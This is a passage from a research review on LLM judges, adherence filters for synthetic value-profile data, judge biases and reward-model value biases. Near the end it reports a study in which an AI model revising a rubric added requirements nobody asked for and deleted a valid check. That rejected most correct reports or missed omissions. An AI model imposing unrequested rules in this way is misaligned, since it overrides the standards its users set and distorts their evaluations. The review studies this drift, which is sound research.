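| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 92 | 95 | 83 | 366 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 91 | 82 | 68 | 76 | 317 |

Half of Opus's 34 failures were in the app environment. There, it failed to be impolite for all five personas that required it, and avoided storytelling for only one of the five that should have. Li and colleagues think the model's training to be polite overrode the persona. GPT-5.6-sol had a different limit, failing to be long-winded in all 20 trials that required it.

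Testing both extremes reveals such habits. A model that was always polite would pass every trial that called for politeness, so a developer who ran only those trials would conclude that it followed the profile perfectly. Including the impolite personas would cut its score to 50%.

Some failures on the web had another cause, because the agents often stopped early or produced so little text that a trait had no chance to show. Counting these trials as failures treats a missing opportunity as poor adherence, as in the flour problem.

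The 91.5% figure applies only to style, since none of the ten traits is a moral, religious or political value. It also relies entirely on one judge, Opus 4.8 itself. The judge knew which behaviour to look for and had to cite evidence for each verdict, but Li and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human ones or test whether the personas behaved like real users. A similar trial for a value-profile dataset could give a model the same request twice, with opposed values, and check whether each response follows the value it was given.

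### How well judges agree with people

Published agreement figures range from little better than chance to above 90%, largely because the studies set the judges different tasks.

In a particularly difficult test, Dong, Hu and Collier gave models a description of a real person, often little more than demographic details, and had them predict which of two answers that person had chosen. GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM (chatbot conversations rated by people from 75 countries), 63.5% on American opinion surveys and 59.1% on reactions to distressing news articles, where guessing would be right half the time. It reached 94.6% on a fourth dataset, made from Reddit posts. But in that dataset only one of the two options openly displayed a trait from the description, so the task was closer to spotting a mention of the profile than to predicting a preference.

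They blamed the low figures mainly on descriptions with too little detail. They also had the models rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 rated its certainty as high, it was right about 90% of the time on PRISM items and about 80% of the time on survey items. But it did so for only 120 of the 991 PRISM items and 480 of the 3,015 survey items. A filter that kept only high-certainty verdicts would discard more than four-fifths of such data, and possibly more for some values than for others.

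A model can reach a confident, correct verdict without relying on the profile. When the researchers removed everything from the PRISM descriptions except religion, GPT-4 was still highly certain about 92 items and right on 88% of them. One of the two answers was often so much better that almost anyone would have chosen it. On the surveys, where neither option was better in general, the same change reduced the number of highly certain verdicts from 480 to 10.

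Judges do much better when the criteria are explicit. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built tasks that make an AI agent choose between two values, such as loyalty and fairness. For each task, a fixed rubric described the actions that earned 0, 1 or 2 points for each value. Three psychologists and an LLM judge used these rubrics to score the same 100 records of agents' actions.

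The judge gave the same score as the psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. Its overall scores for each value had a rank correlation of 0.91 with theirs, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 92 of the 100 cases, it also agreed with them on which value the agent had favoured, or that neither had clearly won. The psychologists were consistent with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 for the panel's average scores, where 1 is perfect consistency. When the judge differed from them, it most often gave full marks for something they considered only partly done. In a filter, that error would let through responses that only partly follow their profiles.

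The two studies differ mainly in where the right answer comes from. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the rubric defines it, and the judge is given all the information it needs. In the 2024 study, the right answer was a real person's choice, and the description might not have included enough information to predict it. The judges in the newer study are also likely to be stronger, but a stronger model still can't recover information missing from the description.

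Two other recent studies of personas also found high agreement on well-defined questions. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-playing agents correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) used a checklist and found correlations between the judge and human annotators of 0.87 to 0.91 on whether a response embodied its persona, but only 0.36 to 0.69 on whether the style stayed consistent over several turns. The annotators also disagreed with one another about style, so the question may have been too vague to answer reliably.

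### Outside raters and the person described

In all of these studies except the 2024 one, the humans were outsiders who judged somebody else's profile or behaviour. To measure how much that matters, Dong, Hu and Collier had three crowd workers read a description of the respondent and predict the answer to each of 300 survey questions. The majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4's 62.3%. Pairs of workers agreed about 60% of the time.

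A judge can agree with outside raters very often and still frequently fail to match the person's own choice. Suppose a judge agrees with the raters on 92% of two-way choices, and the raters match the person on 63%. The judge then matches the person on at most 71% of choices, if it differs from the raters only when they are wrong, and at least 55%, if it differs only when they are right.

Outside raters and model judges can also make the same mistake. When a profile leaves something out, both have to fill the gap with what they expect of such people. They might agree that a practising Catholic would want advice about grief to mention prayer, when this particular Catholic would find it intrusive. Their agreement would then reflect a shared stereotype, and adding more outside raters would not correct it.

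A synthetic profile has no real person behind it who could choose the response they prefer. Outside raters can still check whether a response adheres to the profile, because they need only the profile and the response to do so. To find out whether adherence leads to answers that people want, a developer needs real people to describe their own values and then choose between responses written for them. Running the filter on those responses would show how often it rejects the ones they chose.

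## Why strict adherence checks can favour exaggeration

The answer that follows a profile most obviously may not be the one the person would choose. In the loan example, the fitting answer was to lend the money if the person could still pay their own bills. Another answer might be "Family is everything. Give him the $8,000 and never ask for it back." A judge scoring how clearly each answer puts family before money could easily prefer the second. But that answer is an *exaggeration*, because it expresses the value more strongly than the profile, which ranks family above money without suggesting that money is unimportant.

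There is an argument that strict adherence filters favour such answers:

1. Responses that display a trait or value strongly are easier to recognise as adherent.
2. Generators write less well for some profiles than for others, especially profiles whose traits seldom occur together.
3. A strict filter keeps the responses that are easiest to recognise as adherent.
4. Filtered data therefore contains a larger share of exaggerated responses and typical profiles than the original pool.

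Researchers have tested the first two claims directly, with mixed results for the second. The third claim does little more than describe how a high threshold works. The conclusion is an inference, since none of the studies below filtered a dataset by adherence and measured exaggeration before and after.

### Strong displays are easier to recognise

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the persona-steering study by Liu and colleagues, in which seven language models wrote statements for personas that combined a demographic label with a stance. GPT-4 then classified each statement by which of two opposing stances it supported. On a sample of 1,200 statements, its labels closely matched those of crowd workers (an F1 score of 96.3%, which accounts for both misses and false alarms). Many of the disagreements involved statements that were only weakly related to the stance, or that mentioned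 both sides and favoured one. A person with mild or conflicted views might well make such statements.

Some rubrics also give strong displays higher scores by design. A five-point rubric that Li, Wei and colleagues tested gives 5 to a "clearly consistent" reply and 3 to a "genuinely uncertain" one. *PHASE-Tree* (2026), a paper on role-play over long conversations, gives a reply 2 if it shows at most one of the character's traits and 4 if it combines several. With a threshold of 4, a reply to a question that involves only one trait would fail.

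Tests in which a judge guesses the profile also tend to favour exaggeration. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates a subject's defining characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. By that definition, caricatures should do very well on a guessing test.

Some traits are also more visible than others. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) adjusted models' internal features to produce text with particular personality traits. LLM judges recognised conscientiousness in 94% of cases and people in 98%, but they recognised openness in only 50% and 30%, respectively. The method may have failed to produce much openness. Either way, a filter that required a visible trait would keep more of the conscientious text.

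A small example with invented rates shows how the threshold matters. Suppose that every response in a pool supports the right value, but 30% of them exaggerate it:

| | Restrained responses | Exaggerated responses | Exaggerated share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 70% of the pool | 30% of the pool | 30% |
| Filter keeps scores of 4 and 5 | 85% pass | 95% pass | 32% |
| Filter keeps only 5 | 30% pass | 80% pass | 53% |

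The lenient filter hardly changes the mix, while the strict one makes exaggerated responses the majority.

However, judges don't always favour a strong display. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a user greets the *Star Wars* character Obi-Wan Kenobi. One reply plays the part enthusiastically, and the other explains that it comes from an AI. Twelve of 21 language models preferred the second reply, while all six people who chose a winner preferred the first. The question was which reply was better overall, so a rubric about staying in character might have changed the models' verdicts.

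### Which profiles do generators write less well for?

Liu and colleagues measured steerability as the percentage of a model's statements that supported the stance it was given. The averages for the seven models were:

| Topic of the stance | Congruous personas | Incongruous personas |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, so even a perfect judge would change the mix of personas. If incongruous personas wrote 20% of the political statements in a pool, removing only the statements that took the wrong side would reduce these personas' share to 17%.

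Incongruous political views are common. Liu and colleagues calculated from survey data that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most steerable model but gave the narrowest portrayals. Semantic diversity, the average distance between the embeddings of a model's statements for a persona, was 0.186 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.353 to 0.535 for the other models. A filter that scored each statement separately would have passed nearly all of its output without detecting how similar the statements were.

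The statements for incongruous personas were also less exaggerated, scoring 0.114 compared with 0.146 on a measure of how far they overstated demographic features. Liu and colleagues expected this, because someone with a view typical of their group is more likely to use the group's stereotypical language. If a judge treats that language as a sign of adherence, incongruous personas are disadvantaged twice, because more of their responses take the wrong side and the rest contain less of that language.

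All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer evidence is less clear. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* compared eight models' simulated survey answers with real ones and found that, after correcting for sampling noise, the simulations were no less accurate for unusual combinations of traits. They appeared less accurate before the correction because few real respondents belong to a rare group, so the survey gives only a rough estimate of that group's views, which makes any simulation look worse. For Republican atheists, the average error was 0.277 (the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to match), and sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of it. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical profiles.

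The study warns that the same noise may have misled earlier researchers. This noise can't easily explain the gap Liu and colleagues found, because they compared each statement with the stance in the prompt, not with the answers of a small survey group. The newer study gave models only demographic traits, so it did not test whether models follow an unusual view that a profile states outright.

It did find that when a persona had two traits, models mostly behaved as if it had one, and they dropped race and religion more often than the real data justified. GPT-4o-mini mainly dropped minority identities, such as Black, Jewish and atheist. *SimBench* (2025) found that models' accuracy fell by 9.9 points when they had to simulate groups defined by religious practice, and by 5.0 points for political groups. It measured this on questions where groups differed a lot, so these drops are probably larger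 than usual.

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) also studied incongruous personas, using three small open models. With ordinary prompting, the variety of wording differed by less than one percentage point between congruous and incongruous personas. This is reassuring about style, but it does not show whether the texts expressed the right views.

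Models can also miss a trait by exaggerating a related one. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) describes a scene between two manipulative villains. Claude Opus 4.1 had them snarl and shove each other, while GLM-4.6 gave them "calculated smiles and subtle provocations". A judge looking for hostility might score Opus's version higher, although it misses the manipulation that defines both characters.

### What high fidelity can hide

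In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao and colleagues tested whether following personas closely makes a simulated population more like a real one. Eight models played the 1,144 personas that passed the manual screening. Answering as each persona, the models rated 44 statements about themselves from 1 to 5 in a standard Big Five personality test. The researchers compared these ratings with answers from 2,058 real people.

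Each persona's profile assigned a low, neutral or high level of each trait. Fidelity was the Spearman rank correlation between these levels and the personas' scores, which depends only on the order of the scores. It is high if personas assigned a high level of a trait score above those assigned a neutral level, and the neutral personas score above those assigned a low level. A value of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship.

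To measure how far apart the groups were, they used Cohen's d:

d = (mean score of high personas − mean score of low personas) / standard deviation within the groups

If the high personas average 3.8, the low ones 3.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, then d is 1. If the averages are 4.9 and 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.3, d is 12. Xiao and colleagues note that personality differences between groups of people usually have a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and that about 2 counts as "huge".

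| Model | Fidelity | Cohen's d | Coverage of the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| HER-32B | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.06 |

Every model with fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 6 means that a randomly chosen low persona would outscore a randomly chosen high one only about once in 90,000 comparisons.

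The usual benchmark for "huge" makes these results look somewhat more extreme than they are. It comes from comparisons such as those between demographic groups, whereas these personas were high or low on the trait being measured. If real people with normally distributed scores were sorted into thirds by those scores, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a d of about 4.1, and fidelity would be 0.94. Qwen3-32B had the same fidelity, but its d was more than three times as large. Once the groups are in the right order, moving them further apart raises d without improving fidelity. If "high" and "low" meant the top and bottom tenths, d would be about 8.5 for real people, so the two models just below 8 may not be exaggerating.

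This evidence supports the argument about filters only indirectly, because the personas answered a questionnaire and no judge selected their answers. But an adherence check that tests only whether a response is on the right side of a trait would miss exaggeration, as the fidelity score does.

Lower fidelity did not make the population more realistic either. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its personas least and had the smallest d, but it also had the worst coverage of the human range. To calculate coverage, the researchers drew a sphere around each real person's set of 44 answers, large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours, and took the fraction of spheres that contained at least one simulated persona. MiniMax's answers varied a great deal, but mostly in ways that real people's answers do not.

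### Fine-tuning on personas narrowed the range

Fine-tuning on role-play data reduced coverage in both comparisons Xiao and colleagues made. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 for CoSER-Qwen-32B. HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning, had a coverage of 0.38.

Fine-tuning also reduced d, from 7.8 to 4.1 for Llama and from 13.7 to 9.6 for Qwen, so exaggeration does not explain these drops. CoSER-Llama-8B's answers were closer to bland, since 83.7% of them were the neutral 3. The researchers did not compare training sets filtered with different thresholds. The results therefore show that persona training can narrow a population, but not that strict filtering causes the narrowing.

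The study has other limits. Most of its models were open, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All the real people were in the United States, while the personas came from several countries. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide sample would be even harder to cover. But they deliberately chose unusual combinations of attributes, so some personas may have fallen outside the American range for good reasons.

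How much models exaggerate also depends on the task. When the same personas judged moral dilemmas, their political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in their answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained 60–69% of the variation in simulated attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10% among real people. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated patients seldom chose extreme answers about their trust in health care. So a developer can't assume from personality tests that a generator will exaggerate moral or religious values.

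### Getting the stated trait right and the rest wrong

A response can also express the stated trait at a reasonable strength but get the rest of the person wrong. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) studied this with HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. They instructed GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as people with high or low levels of particular traits, then gave them a 100-item questionnaire. Each trait moved in the requested direction.

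In real people the traits are related, so someone who is unusually high on one tends to differ on others too. Feng and colleagues compared the correlations between all 15 pairs of traits in each model's personas with those in 500 people from five countries and regions. DeepSeek's pattern correlated with the human one at 0.432, and Llama's at only 0.056. The patterns from two groups of people correlated at 0.558, so DeepSeek came fairly close to a realistic maximum. The researchers describe the personas as "legible but not faithful".

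The study also measured how much the other traits changed for each unit of change in the requested one. GPT-4o-mini's average error relative to the human pattern was 0.34 when the prompt asked for a low level of the trait and 0.69 when it asked for a high level. Llama's error rose from 0.51 to 0.87, while DeepSeek's rose only from 0.30 to 0.37. The prompts were short descriptions of a trait, so longer profiles might work better.

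More detail doesn't necessarily help, though. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that models' behaviour differed less between personas as the persona descriptions became more complex.

An adherence judge would not detect the errors that Feng and colleagues found, because it compares a response only with what the profile states. Suppose a profile describes someone as very honest, and the response also portrays them as timid and humourless. The judge can confirm the honesty, but nothing in the profile contradicts the other two traits.

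### Obedience and realism are different aims

Defenders of strict filters can reply that much of this evidence concerns simulation. A simulated population should resemble a real one, including its many mild and inconsistent people. But a model that follows value profiles advises one person at a time, and it should be judged by whether it does what that person asked.

Clear examples may be better for teaching a model to use a value profile. If a dataset contained the same cautious compromise for someone who puts family first and someone who puts savings first, fine-tuning on it would teach the model that the profile makes little difference.

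This is a good argument for making responses clearly different, but they can be clearly different without being exaggerated. The fitting answer to the loan question is already easy to distinguish from "Leave it in the bank". Telling the person to give the money away increases the contrast without making the family value any clearer.

Exaggeration also removes information about how strongly people hold a value. Some people put family first when the sacrifice is manageable, and others do so whatever the sacrifice. If the filter keeps only the most emphatic answers for both, the model learns to treat them alike. Users with moderate views would then get advice meant for people with extreme ones, even though they had described themselves accurately.

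A high adherence score also doesn't show that the responses are varied. When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on short, mostly typical personas by a standard method, it chose the right answer 99.9% of the time, but only 28% of the two-word sequences in its text were distinct. Their own method was slightly less accurate (97.6%) but raised the share of distinct sequences to 52%. It also scored higher than standard fine-tuning on a measure of exaggeration (0.862 compared with 0.725), so more varied wording did not make the portrayals more moderate.

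### Rubrics with an upper limit

A rubric can penalise responses that express a trait too strongly as well as too weakly. *Speech-DRAME* (2025), a benchmark for spoken role-play, does this for emotional intensity. A well-calibrated performance scores 5, a slightly exaggerated or dull one scores 3, and an overacted or underplayed one scores 2. *EduPersona* (2025), which tests simulated students, instructs the judge that consistency "does not require repetition or extremity" and that natural expression counts for more than exaggerated signs of a trait.

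Another approach is to measure strength without treating more as better. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) has a judge rate how strongly a response expresses a persona from 0 to 4 and specifies that "no level is preferred". A developer could then keep a response only if

|s − t| ≤ k

where s is the strength the judge reports, t is the strength the profile calls for, and k is the largest acceptable difference.

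For this to work, each score needs a concrete meaning. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives an example for assertiveness. At level 3, a person states their view but leaves the decision to others. At level 5, they push others towards what they want and keep arguing when someone disagrees. If the profile specifies level 3 and k is 1, a response at level 5 fails. An ordinary filter that required a score of at least 4 would keep the level 5 response and reject a level 3 response that matched the profile exactly.

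Most value profiles do not specify how strongly the person holds each value. "Family comes before money" ranks the two but does not specify how much money the person would give up. A developer could include the strength when generating the profile, with wording such as "would lend a relative any money they could spare". The judge could then compare the response with that description.

Judges may be less reliable in the middle of the scale, where their accuracy matters most for this kind of filter. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge against people on pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs does not show whether the judge can tell a suitable text that should score 50 from an exaggerated one that should score 70.

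Comparing responses directly may help. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), judges assessed six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. They agreed on which of two replies was better 88% of the time when they compared the replies with human-written ones, and 75% of the time when they scored each reply separately. Synthetic profiles have no human-written replies, but a developer could commission a few hundred at known strengths and use them as reference points.

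An upper limit should also cover how often a value appears. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up a preference repeatedly, mention private information in the wrong setting, or personalise an answer that doesn't need it. A filter that scores one response at a time can't detect that a model has mentioned a user's Catholic faith in twenty conversations, which could annoy the user even if each mention is mild.

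Replacing "strong" with "realistic" in the rubric would be riskier. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), people judging simulated behaviour sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones. A realism score could therefore reduce overacting but still favour typical people. Models can also learn to satisfy such a score superficially. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model with a reward that scored how human-like its replies were but ignored the context, and the replies became more natural in wording but less logically consistent. A reward model that also included the context gave a better balance.

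## When the judge's own values decide

Two responses can follow their profiles equally well and still get different scores from the same judge. The judge may react to form, such as length or emotional tone. It may favour familiar text, such as its own output or that of a related model. Or it may favour some values over others, and mark down a response that says "let the money go and keep your brother" even when the profile puts family first.

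Any of these biases could change pass rates more for some values than for others, and even a bias that lowers every score equally acts like a stricter threshold. None of the experiments described below measured pass rates by value in a profile dataset, so any claim that a judge's bias changes the mix of values is an inference.

### Position, tone and citations

The best-known fault of LLM judges is favouring a response because of its position, but newer judges mostly don't do this. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave seven LLM judges pairs of responses and changed one detail that should not matter. They measured the share of verdicts that changed, then subtracted the share that also changed when they repeated the same question. By this measure, swapping the order of the responses changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21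 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, but at most 6 for the five judges from 2026.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded responses, whereas all five newer judges often stopped choosing the better response once it was padded. Emotional tone and citations also still changed verdicts. The same effects appeared in eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run. Rewriting the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. In another set of questions, adding an invented citation to the better response cut accuracy from 66% to 41%.

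Position has no obvious connection with values, and it does not matter when a judge scores one response at a time, but tone and citations may well be connected with values. A fitting response for someone who lives by scripture might quote it, and one for someone who values emotional openness might be openly emotional. A judge that penalised quotations or emotion would keep fewer of these responses. But the emotional rewrites in the experiment may also have made the answers less clear. The citations were fake and some were implausible, so a judge might treat a real Bible verse differently.

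Reassuringly, a sentence giving an assistant an identity such as refugee or Muslim changed no more of the decision models' verdicts than one calling it a software engineer. Lukassen and colleagues caution that a test with such artificial labels does not show whether judges treat these groups fairly. A label also differs from advice that expresses a group's beliefs.

### What the numbers on a rubric do

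The numbers on a scoring scale should only be labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges treat them that way by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, while keeping every description the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should give 6 − s where it previously gave s.

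Judges don't always repeat their scores, so the team compared agreement between the two directions with agreement between two runs in the normal direction. When Gemma-4-31B rated summaries, it repeated its score 97.7% of the time, but its normal and converted scores matched only 80.8% of the time. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

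For most judges, score numbering had a small effect when they checked a summary's claims against its source and a larger one when they assessed theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges do better when they can check a criterion against another text, although not all of their results fit this explanation. An adherence check involves both tasks, because the judge can compare the response with the profile but must also work out what the profile means for this person's problem. If that is harder for some values, score numbering could affect their scores more.

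Scoring in both directions and averaging the results makes the scores depend less on numbering. It improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, mostly by a small amount, but it requires twice as many scoring runs.

### Favouring familiar text

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers, including their own, to medical questions. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every model did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest.

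The comparison with other judges matters because a strong model may correctly rank its own answer first. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly separates bias from quality by subtracting a reference judgment of the answer from the score given by the model that wrote it.

Some judges also favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to do this, though some older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own output and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) checked three model families and found no significant family preference. Its largest estimate was 0.035 standard deviations, with the judge marking its own family down. Developers therefore have to test the particular judge and generator they use.

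If one model writes and judges every response, a preference for its own text raises all the scores and does not necessarily favour any value. The preference would matter if different models wrote for different values, and it could matter if it is stronger for some of a model's own responses than for others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a judge finds a text. If a model's responses for unusual people are less predictable than its usual advice, a judge that prefers predictable text would give them lower scores.

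### When the rubric leaves the winner open

A judge's values can also decide the outcome when the rubric does not specify how to weigh one criterion against another. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Response A describes two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while Response B briefly recommends one way.

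| Criterion | A | B | One set of weights | Another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Score for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

Both sets of weights are consistent with the rubric, which lists the criteria without ranking them. To put this generally, let xₖ be 1 if A does better on criterion k, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal, and let wₖ be the weight of that criterion. The rubric supports A only if

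Σ wₖxₖ > 0

for every set of weights the rubric allows, and it supports B only if the sum is always negative. Here the sum is 0.4 with one set and −0.4 with the other, so neither response wins. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for naming a winner in such a case without stating the extra assumption that decides it. The term describes the verdict and makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

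To test for this, they generated pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing 66 with 11, and scored each answer on five pass-or-fail criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each answer did better than the other on at least one criterion. Six judges that did not reason before answering received only the exact results for each criterion and a rule for using them. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule explicitly prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting.

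All six judges correctly handled every case that had no conflict. When there was a conflict, they still named a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). The researchers then swapped the labels A and B to see which choices depended on the order. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same response both times, and it was always the one that won on more criteria. In those cases, the judges had followed the majority rule that their instructions prohibited. Many of the other choices depended on the order, so majority rule does not explain all the errors.

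Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the judges received exact results. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicting criteria. But real answers do not come with exact results, and most rubrics do not include such a rule. When GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, read the answers and had no instructions about trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflict presentations (200 pairs, each in both orders). In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it did not state the assumption behind its choice. Its own scores showed a conflict every time. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner in these conflicts.

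### A profile with conflicting clauses

The same problem arises when the man who hides his loss of faith from his parents asks whether to take communion at his sister's wedding. Suppose his profile has three clauses: he values honesty, does not want to hurt his parents, and wants family occasions to go smoothly. One response is "Don't take it, and tell your parents why before the wedding." Another is "Take it. Your sister's wedding isn't the day for this."

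The first response satisfies the honesty clause and the second satisfies the two family clauses, so a judge that counted clauses would choose the second. If the model that wrote the profile had combined the two family clauses into one, the responses would tie. If it had also split honesty into "tells the truth" and "hates pretending", the first response would win by two to one. The profile would describe the same man each time, but which value counted for more would depend on how the profile was divided into clauses.

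A consistent preference in the judge would have a large effect over many profiles. Suppose a pipeline writes one response of each kind for 1,000 conflicted people and keeps the judge's choice. If the judge chooses family peace 800 times, the model trains on four times as many examples of keeping quiet as of telling the truth, even though none of the profiles ranked the two. A judge that gives each response a single adherence score also has to weigh the clauses, but a developer couldn't tell from the scores how it did so.

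### Values that reward models inherit

Some pipelines filter with a reward model instead. Developers usually build one by further training an existing language model, and the reward model can inherit preferences from it that nobody chose for the filter.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They recorded how each model scored individual words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and versions asking for the worst. They then used word lists from psychology to compare the scores for words related to *agency*, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success), and *communion*, which concerns relationships (love, family).

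Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also favored communion words, but by a smaller margin, with an average of 3.67 to 2.33.

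The differences were already present in the language models underneath. To show this, the researchers treated the change from one language model to another as if a reward had caused it. If p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give a word, its score is

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Without the first factor, words that neither model would use could dominate the ranking. A high score means a reward would have to favour that word to turn Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

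Training on more preferences narrowed the gap but did not reliably remove it. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs and identical settings, the gap shrank during roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. They needed about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. Qwen-based reward models favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and that much data did not close their gap with either the Llama or the Gemma models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs.

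A developer might therefore change the balance between family-first and independence-first responses by choosing a different base model for the filter. The size of the change is unknown because the main experiments scored single words without a value profile. A preference for the word "family" may have little effect on the score of a detailed answer about a loan. The Cohen's d compares two groups of reward models, so it does not measure the difference between one judge's scores for two values.

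### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of different groups of Americans. For each question, Elle converted a model's scores for the possible answers into shares that add up to 1, as if the model were a population of respondents. The measure of alignment with a group was the average over all questions of

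1 − D/(N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and D is how far the shares would have to move along the ordered answers to match the group's.

How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The similarity was especially strong for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost absent for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Developers who expect reward models to favour urban graduates might therefore miss this bias.

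Elle also tried to steer the models by describing a person from the target group before each question. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale), and most models matched the group better without the description. This is worrying for a filter because a reward model whose scores depend little on the person described would rate the same advice highest for everyone.

However, the descriptions gave only demographic traits, such as sex or age, not anyone's values. Most of the data also dates from 2024. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model for Janus on pairs of responses written for different system messages, and none of the seven models had that kind of training.

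### Rubrics that drift towards their reviser

A judge's standards can also enter through the rubric, especially if a developer has a model improve it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using reports about security weaknesses in simulated computer systems. They had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. Their handwritten rubric required a report to pass every one of a set of yes-or-no checks, and 97% of the correct reports did.

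The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 review the rubric for ambiguity and gaps. After four rounds, the rubric passed only 6% of the correct reports, because the model had added requirements that weren't part of the task, mostly that reports explain how to fix the weaknesses. Another rubric, derived from labelled examples, included a check for any real weakness the report had left out. Opus deleted this check as "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Both rubrics moved towards the model's own idea of a good report, though the first became too strict and the second too lenient.

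The same thing happened with human labels. A rubric for checking whether answers were faithful to their sources passed 71% of the answers that annotators had accepted, and 46% after one round of review. Replacing the judge while keeping the rubric changed the results of the security experiment by only a few points, although all the judges and revisers were Claude models.

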